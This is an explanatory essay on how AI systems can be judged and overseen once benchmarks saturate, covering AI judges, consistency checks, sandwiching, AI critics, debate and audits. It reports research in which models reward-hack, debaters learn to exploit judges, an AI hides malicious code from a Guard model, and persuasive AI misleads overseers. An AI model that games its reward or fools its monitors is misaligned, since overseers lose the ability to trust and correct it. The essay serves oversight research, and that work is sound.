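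METR turns such results into an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and a model would achieve the same improvement. The model is the better buy only below that budget. The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human costs are very uncertain because they come from two contributors' recollections and another AI model's guesses. But timing the training program could still reveal a difference between two models that were both far better than human programmers, until the program can't get any faster.

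### AI models as judges

Grading a business report takes judgment. For GDPval, OpenAI paid professionals to compare pieces of work like this, and each comparison took over an hour. Artificial Analysis uses a cheaper version called GDPval-AA, in which Gemini 3 Pro compares two models' work on the same request and picks a winner or calls a tie. The company converts these results into Elo ratings. When it added the test to its index, GPT-5.2 had 1,428 points, Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,399 and GLM-4.7 had 1,185. By the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.2 should win 54% of comparisons against Opus and 80% against GLM.

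An AI judge can make thousands of these comparisons in a day, but the extra volume doesn't remove its biases. AI judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers written by the same model or a closely related one. The position bias is easy to correct, because the evaluator can repeat every comparison with the order reversed. The bias towards related models is harder to remove, because the judge may recognize their style even when the answers are unlabelled. If a judge chose a related model's answer over an equally good one 55% of the time, the related model would gain 35 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus.

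Using judges from several companies reduces this favouritism, but not the blind spots the judges share. In a test included in METR's November update, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a bad sign for using AI judges on work with no answer key, though philosophy may be unusually hard for them.

### What solved tasks still reveal

A benchmark that every leading model passes may still be useful. As with the cubic equations, a judge who understands the steps behind the answers may be able to tell two models apart even when all their answers are right.

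*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether AI judges can do this. To simulate saturation with past models, the researchers grouped them by the half-year of their release. For each half-year, they took the three best models from the previous one and marked as easy every question that all three had answered correctly. An AI judge then compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of how models had solved the easy questions. It saw only correct solutions, so it couldn't rank a model lower for a wrong answer.

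The researchers used the older models, whose abilities they knew, to convert these comparisons into a predicted ability for each new model. They then checked the predictions against the new models' results on the harder questions, which the judge had never seen. The test covered 16 new models and four fields.

The table shows the average squared error of the predictions. The baseline simply gives every new model the average ability of the older ones.

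| Field | Baseline | Pairwise AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

Judges who scored each transcript on its own did much worse, with an error of 1.01, and a formula based on features such as length and writing style had an error of 0.86. So the pairwise judges weren't just rewarding long answers. They apparently saw something in how the stronger models worked, and in coding, cybersecurity and science their errors grew by three to four times when the researchers hid the models' reasoning.

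The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. By the study's overall ability estimates, roughly three quarters of the baseline's error in coding comes from that assumption. But someone who knew the average improvement in advance and gave every new model the same score would still have had an error of about 0.4. The judges' error was 0.14, well below that, so they could also distinguish models of the same generation.

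The judge's estimates are too imprecise to rank close competitors. A squared error of 0.26 means it typically misses by about half a unit, but in mathematics the five best models from early 2026 were within a quarter of a unit of each other. Unless the judge errs by about the same amount for all five, their order would be largely luck.

Results were also less reliable in mathematics and science than in the other two fields. Neither mathematics nor science showed a statistically significant improvement over the baseline, and when the researchers went back to early 2024, the judges failed to beat the baseline in four of ten cases. The worst failure came in early 2025, with the first openly available models that reason at length before answering. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated these models' mathematical ability by 2 to 3 units. The average squared error was 6.20, compared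 with 0.24 for models of the same period that didn't reason this way.

The unfamiliar reasoning text caused part of the error, but hiding it only brought the error down to 3.37. The judges had learned what ability looked like in one kind of model, and the new kind solved problems differently. This is a serious weakness in a method for tracking progress, because large jumps often come from new ways of working. People relying on the judges would have thought that little had changed.

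The method also requires transcripts that companies don't always provide. Most of the models in the study were open-weight and showed their reasoning, but six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did not. The judges still beat the baseline on all six, but only in coding. The method also needs a harder test that older models have taken, because its predictions are calibrated against that test. If the harder test were saturated too, nobody could check whether the judges were still right.

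### Checking whether a model contradicts itself

People can spot some of a model's mistakes without knowing the right answer or having a better model to ask. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a lower chance of getting through the group stage, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, because a team has to get through the group stage to win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general method, which is to find questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, then test whether the model's answers are related in that way too.

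The first tests used chess. Leela, a very strong engine, rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Swapping the two sides' positions, or playing the only legal move, shouldn't change who is winning. Across hundreds of thousands of positions, Leela's ratings before and after these changes nearly always agreed, but in a few cases they differed wildly. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move it recommended, it put Black's chance at zero.

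A contradiction also shows the minimum size of the error. Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and, asked separately, a 50% chance of not passing. If the true chance of passing is q, the errors are |0.7 − q| and |0.5 − (1 − q)| = |q − 0.5|. Their sum is at least 0.2 for any q, so at least one forecast is off by 10 percentage points or more. You can work this out before the vote.

Fluri and colleagues asked two OpenAI models for forecasts and counted large contradictions of three kinds. Negation compares an event with its opposite, and paraphrasing asks the same question in different words. The third check uses Bayes' rule, under which P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A). The last column gives GPT-4's results when they told it to write down the opposite question and answer both together.

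| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The better model was more consistent, so these checks can give some information about capability. Leela also became more consistent when it had more time to search. But the instruction cut the contradictions on negation by nearly three quarters without making GPT-4 more consistent on the other two checks. A company that trained its model on one of these checks could therefore improve the score without improving the forecasts. The models are very old, and current ones would probably do much better on all three checks, which would make the remaining contradictions harder to find. Fluri and colleagues already had to use a targeted search to find the worst ones in chess.

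Consistency also can't show that an answer is right. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes all three checks perfectly. Her forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, rewording a question doesn't change her answer, and both sides of Bayes' rule come to 25%. Her forecasts are useless, but a ranking by consistency would put her above GPT-4. Even a well-informed model can be consistently wrong if all its answers rest on the same false belief.

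Consistency checks are better at catching a bad decision than at ranking two good models. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made some of the records longer or more serious and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on the worse one. People can see that something is wrong there without legal training. But a model that refused bail to everyone would pass this check, so passing it doesn't show that a model makes good decisions.

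## Oversight when few people, or none, can judge unaided

Overseeing an AI system includes catching bad decisions before they do harm. Like ranking models, this requires someone to notice when a convincing output is wrong. A model rises in the ranking when a judge accepts its faulty answer, but if an overseer accepts that answer, people act on it, or the developer rewards the model for it and gets more answers like it. Wen and colleagues found a similar result when training for approval made models more convincing but hardly more accurate.

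Ranking models can tolerate more error than checking their work. Suppose a judge has a detection rate of 90%. By the earlier formula, she needs only about 120 judgements to rank models A and B. Now suppose she reviews software for a bank, and the model that writes it introduces 50 security holes over a year. A thief may need only one of them. If she has a 90% chance of catching each hole, her chance of catching all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

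More reviewers help if they miss different holes. With three independent reviewers who each catch 90% of holes, the chance that they catch every hole between them rises to about 95%. If all three miss the same kind of hole, the second and third don't help catch it.

False alarms are also a bigger problem for oversight than for ranking, where they cancel out if they affect both models equally. Suppose one in 1,000 changes to the bank's software is harmful, and the reviewer flags 90% of the harmful changes and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 changes, she flags 90 harmful and 4,995 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of her warnings are real, and her colleagues may stop reading them.

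Researchers in scalable oversight look for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't assess unaided. Most of these methods use AI to help the person judging.

### Testing oversight with sandwiching

To find out whether such a method works, researchers have to know when the judge is wrong, which is difficult if nobody can check the answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed using tasks at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, an approach called sandwiching. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results at the end. The non-experts stand in for all of humanity at a time when no expert can mark the answers.

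In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version with an answer key in place of the experts. Participants could question a chatbot however they liked. One task used multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, and the other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, too long to read in full within the task's five-minute limit.

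| Accuracy | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone (best method) | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Some cross-examined the model, for example by asking about each option separately and restarting the conversation in between to see whether it contradicted itself.

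The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person from each group who had done better unaided than the model, because the test requires judges who are worse than the model. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real overseer wouldn't. Even when the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong on 19% of the exam questions and 12% of the reading questions. An overseer would probably have approved those answers without checking them further.

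The gain on the exam questions may also have a simpler cause than good questioning. With four options, a person who scores 57.2% unaided knows about 43% of the answers and guesses the rest. If she copies the chatbot whenever she doesn't know, and it is right 57.2% of the time (its score when asked directly), she gets

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

or almost exactly the 75.4% that people scored with the model. This assumes that the chatbot does as well on the questions she can't answer as on the rest, so the close match is partly luck. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest the same explanation after reanalysing the data. Participants who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot on an exam question were less likely to get it right. A strategy of copying when in doubt stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

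Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people had little knowledge to add. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An OpenAI model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually right. They scored 55% before they talked to it and 71% afterwards. If they had copied its original answers, they would have scored 75%.

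Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. Overall, this made no reliable difference, but those participants did better on the questions the model had got wrong, which matter most for oversight. In a second study, people checked a stronger model's answers by searching the web and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

These models are now very old, but the results with a newer one were little more encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on questions about facts, long texts and deception. The model got 68.9% right, while the majority answer among the people who tried each question was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

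People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached only about 78%. The actual method missed most of these questions because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In an earlier experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), the model's confidence tracked its accuracy, and human raters beat it where its confidence was low. People can therefore add something if the model's low confidence identifies the questions on which they do better.

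Xu and colleagues also tried showing people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But it rose by 17 points where the model was right and only 5 points where it was wrong, and the smaller increase could be chance. The help mostly led people to copy correct answers, but an overseer needs to catch incorrect ones. Splitting questions into smaller parts helped a lot on long texts but not at all on the three tests of spotting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI was being deceptive.

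### AI critiques

An AI can also help by pointing out possible faults and leaving the judge to decide whether they are real, as in Leike's example of software bugs.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review computer code. To get known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, reviewed the code without help, taking about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. When contractors compared reviews without knowing who had written them, they preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, the figure was 63%.

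CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. It could be set to list more or fewer problems, but longer lists contained more real bugs and more invented ones. Contractors who edited its reviews ended up with more complete ones than contractors working alone, and they invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did. For the bank's reviewer, that combination may be more useful than either a person or a critic alone.

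McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on other kinds of answers, using ones that a contractor had rated flawless. Where the critic flagged a problem, they asked people to look again, and in 24% of these cases people agreed that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor rated answers that the first had called flawless, without seeing a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% also covers answers in which it found no problem. People may also have agreed with a critique because it sounded convincing.

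A critique can also narrow what the judge looks at. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, but the spread was one point instead of five. Four ratings are weak evidence, but the risk to oversight is real. If three reviewers read the same critique first, they may all miss whatever it left out, and the bank no longer has three independent chances to catch each hole.

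### Debate

If the judge can't tell whether a critique is right, she can ask for a critique of the critique. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method that builds on this idea. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. Each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them herself. The method works only if it is harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

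*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two-option questions about science-fiction stories that the judges weren't allowed to read. The debaters, both GPT-4 Turbo, had read the story and could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In a control condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question it. The 21 human judges were selected partly for how often they agreed with one another.

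| Accuracy | Human judges | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

People who could read the stories scored about 89%, so debate nearly made up for not reading them. Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive by generating many arguments and choosing the ones most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate in debates but less accurate when they had a single adviser.

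The judges in this experiment lacked information, not ability. A genuine quotation can settle what happened in a story, but it can't show a non-mathematician that a step in a proof is valid. Earlier work found that debate doesn't consistently help AI judges do better than answering alone when the debaters have no information the judges lack, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

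Later experiments used questions closer to real disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19, and debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Debate helped people with mainstream views and sceptics about equally. A single adviser lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%.

Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people as judges and picked topics few of them would know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who followed the debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser instead.

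The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing between two options. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would give a margin of error of about 10 points. The judges also started below 50%, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy to about 50%, and that rise would account for more than half of the gain.

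Voting helped more. When the researchers combined the verdicts of small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing. An overseer who acted only on confident verdicts would still make mistakes, because in a pooled sample, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were wrong 25% of the time.

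Debates didn't reliably help AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When panels of seven copies of the same model discussed their verdict, judges in the minority who were right abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A developer that replaces human judges with many copies of one model could therefore lose correct objections through discussion.

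### Whether oversight keeps up with stronger models

These experiments test one judge and one level of model, but models keep improving. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how the odds of successful oversight change as the gap between the overseer and the model grows. It treats oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. Every model plays both roles against every other model and gets an Elo rating for each role. In the debate game, the judge is the Guard. In another game, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard has to spot it.

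One plan for overseeing very capable systems is to work in steps. People trust a weak model to oversee a somewhat stronger one, then trust that one to oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the Guard's chance of winning that step. Suppose the final system is 400 points more capable than the first Guard, but the game favours the Guard by 400 points. In a single step they are evenly matched, and oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard wins each with a probability of 76%, and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four steps, the Guard wins each 85% of the time, but the chain succeeds only 52% of the time. Smaller steps are safer individually, but there are more chances to fail.

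For a 400-point gap, and using the best number of steps, Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7% for debate. The rates for the other three games are much lower:

- 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden killer
- 10.0% for finding malicious code
- 9.4% for a role-played attempt by an AI to escape from a company

For comparison, the average Arena rating of the five best models rose by somewhat more than 400 points between May 2023 and early 2026.

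*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reads these results as favouring debate, which did best of the methods tested. More capable debaters were also no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges did better. But even debate failed nearly half the time, and every method's success rate falls when the system being overseen is stronger. No people served as judges, and the models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to a particular company's chances today. Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings as a rough measure of general ability when they tested their method on a counting game. Such ratings can understate the differences between strong models, so a 400-point gap may correspond to a much larger gap in capability.

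### When the model is the better persuader

Debate relies on good arguments moving the judge. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) give a reason to worry about this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom rated their agreement with a political position in the UK from 0 to 100, and did so again after chatting with a persuader.

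AI systems shifted people's views 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours, and could win cash bonuses. They later returned with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive by 4.1 points. In another experiment, compared with people who had chatted about something else, AI increased charitable donations by over three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

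The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. An AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, that number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). These people were in the same position as an overseer who has to judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but a few minutes of persuasion may be enough if an overseer has to approve something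 that day.

A defender of debate can reply that the AI in these conversations had no opponent. Both Khan and Carro found that a single adviser helps less than a debate or does harm. In a debate, the other side is just as fast and can attack a false claim at once. Khan and Carro also limited the length of arguments, and a similar limit in Hackenburg's experiment removed the AI's advantage over people. Finally, Hackenburg's experiment measured opinions on policy, which nobody can mark right or wrong.

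These replies are sound but incomplete. A strict word limit can favour the liar, because a false claim often takes one sentence to make and several to refute. Some questions also can't fit into a few hundred words. Two debaters could each give a plausible summary of OpenAI's 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof, and a judge would have to trust one summary unless the debaters could narrow the dispute to a step she could check. A long argument can also contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Theorists are still trying to solve this problem with new rules for debate.

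Debate may be more useful in training, where a judge's verdicts reward or penalize a model many thousands of times. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests whether debate makes models trained on feedback from another AI less likely to get high scores without doing what the developer intended, which is called reward hacking. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that training with debate reduces reward hacking, compared with standard AI feedback. In another study they cite, training with debate improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

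### How a novice can choose between experts

Most people will never judge a debate between two models. They will hear from experts that a model is safe, or more capable than its rivals, and sometimes from other experts who disagree. The philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed this situation in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), long before anyone applied it to language models. He asked how a novice, who can't assess the experts' evidence, can have good reason to believe one of them over another. He identified five kinds of evidence she might use:

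- the arguments the experts give for their views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past track records

The novice often can't follow the arguments, but Goldman thought she could sometimes judge the experts indirectly. If one expert answers every objection and the other ignores them, that is some evidence for the first. He was cautious about this because well-coached speakers can seem better informed than they are, and Hackenburg's results give much stronger grounds for that caution. If an AI helps one side prepare, the novice may learn more about the quality of the help than about who is right.

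Agreement among experts helps only if they reach their views at least partly independently. Suppose each expert is right 80% of the time. If one says that a model is safe and the novice had no opinion before, she should now think the odds are four to one that it is. If a second expert agrees independently, the odds rise to 16 to one. If the second simply repeats the first, they remain at four to one. If there is a 50% chance that the second is repeating and a 50% chance that she checked for herself, her agreement raises the odds to six to one:

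0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ÷ [0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)] = 0.72 ÷ 0.12 = 6

The judgments of ten specialists who studied together, work for the same company and read the same AI critique may provide little more evidence than the judgment of one. A field with only a handful of specialists can't easily supply more independent judges.

Qualifications have a similar limit. A doctorate shows that other experts once approved of someone's work, but it doesn't show that she can judge work above her own level. In a very small field, the people who could vouch for her are likely to be her colleagues or competitors.

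A novice can assess experts' interests without technical knowledge. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one of two experts works for the company whose model is in question, the novice has a reason to prefer the other. She loses this clue when every qualified expert works for an AI company or depends on one for money or access. She can still look for statements that go against the speaker's interest, as when OpenAI reported that a competitor's model came first on GDPval.

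Goldman considers track records the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. In his example, a novice can't calculate when the next eclipse will occur, but on the predicted day she can see whether the astronomer was right. AI evaluators could build the same kind of record by publishing specific predictions, such as how often a new model will cheat on a set of tasks, before anyone else can test the model.

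A track record is much weaker evidence when disasters are rare. Suppose each new model has a 1% chance of causing one, and an evaluator approves 20 models without looking at them. There is an 82% chance that nothing goes wrong, which would leave her with a perfect record. To find out whether she can detect danger, someone would have to give her models with known faults and count how many she catches, much as McAleese and colleagues did with hidden bugs.

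### Panels, embedded evaluators and audits

Some arrangements already rely on a few people to judge leading models. Goldman's questions apply to all of these arrangements, and so does the practical question of what the judges are allowed to see.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that if OpenAI declared it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI defines AGI roughly as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, so a lot of money depended on the verdict. In the announcement, the companies didn't name the panel's members or explain how they would choose them.

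OpenAI would have gained from an early verdict on AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so a panel they chose jointly would probably have been more trustworthy than one chosen by either alone. But the panel would still have had to decide what counts as passing. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended so heavily on the harness that an expert who favoured either company could have found a respectable reason to prefer the score that suited it. In April 2026 the companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technical progress, which means a verdict on AGI would no longer end those payments.

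The second arrangement puts outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

An evaluator inside a company could see much more than an outsider, including models before their release, training records and the reasoning that companies hide from customers. Seeing the reasoning can matter a lot, as it did for the AI judges that compared models' solutions to easy tasks. The evaluator could also check whether the company had reported all its tests or only those with favorable results.

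For everyone else, the value of the pledge depends on who picks the evaluators, who can dismiss them and what they may publish. For example, OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers have to take METR's word that the review changed none of the post's conclusions. A novice would have better evidence if several groups with different funders evaluated the same model and could publish their disagreements without the company's permission.

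Illinois has gone beyond voluntary pledges by passing a law on audits of AI developers. A law can require a company to open its records against its wishes, but it doesn't by itself remove the conflict of interest familiar from accounting, where companies usually pay the firms that audit them. An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

Audits have one advantage over expert panels. An auditor who can't judge the model's work can often still check whether a company ran the tests it promised, kept the results and acted on them. If a developer says that three people independently reviewed every change to a critical system, she can look for the three reviews and check that none were copied. But she can't tell from the records whether all three reviewers missed the same flaw.
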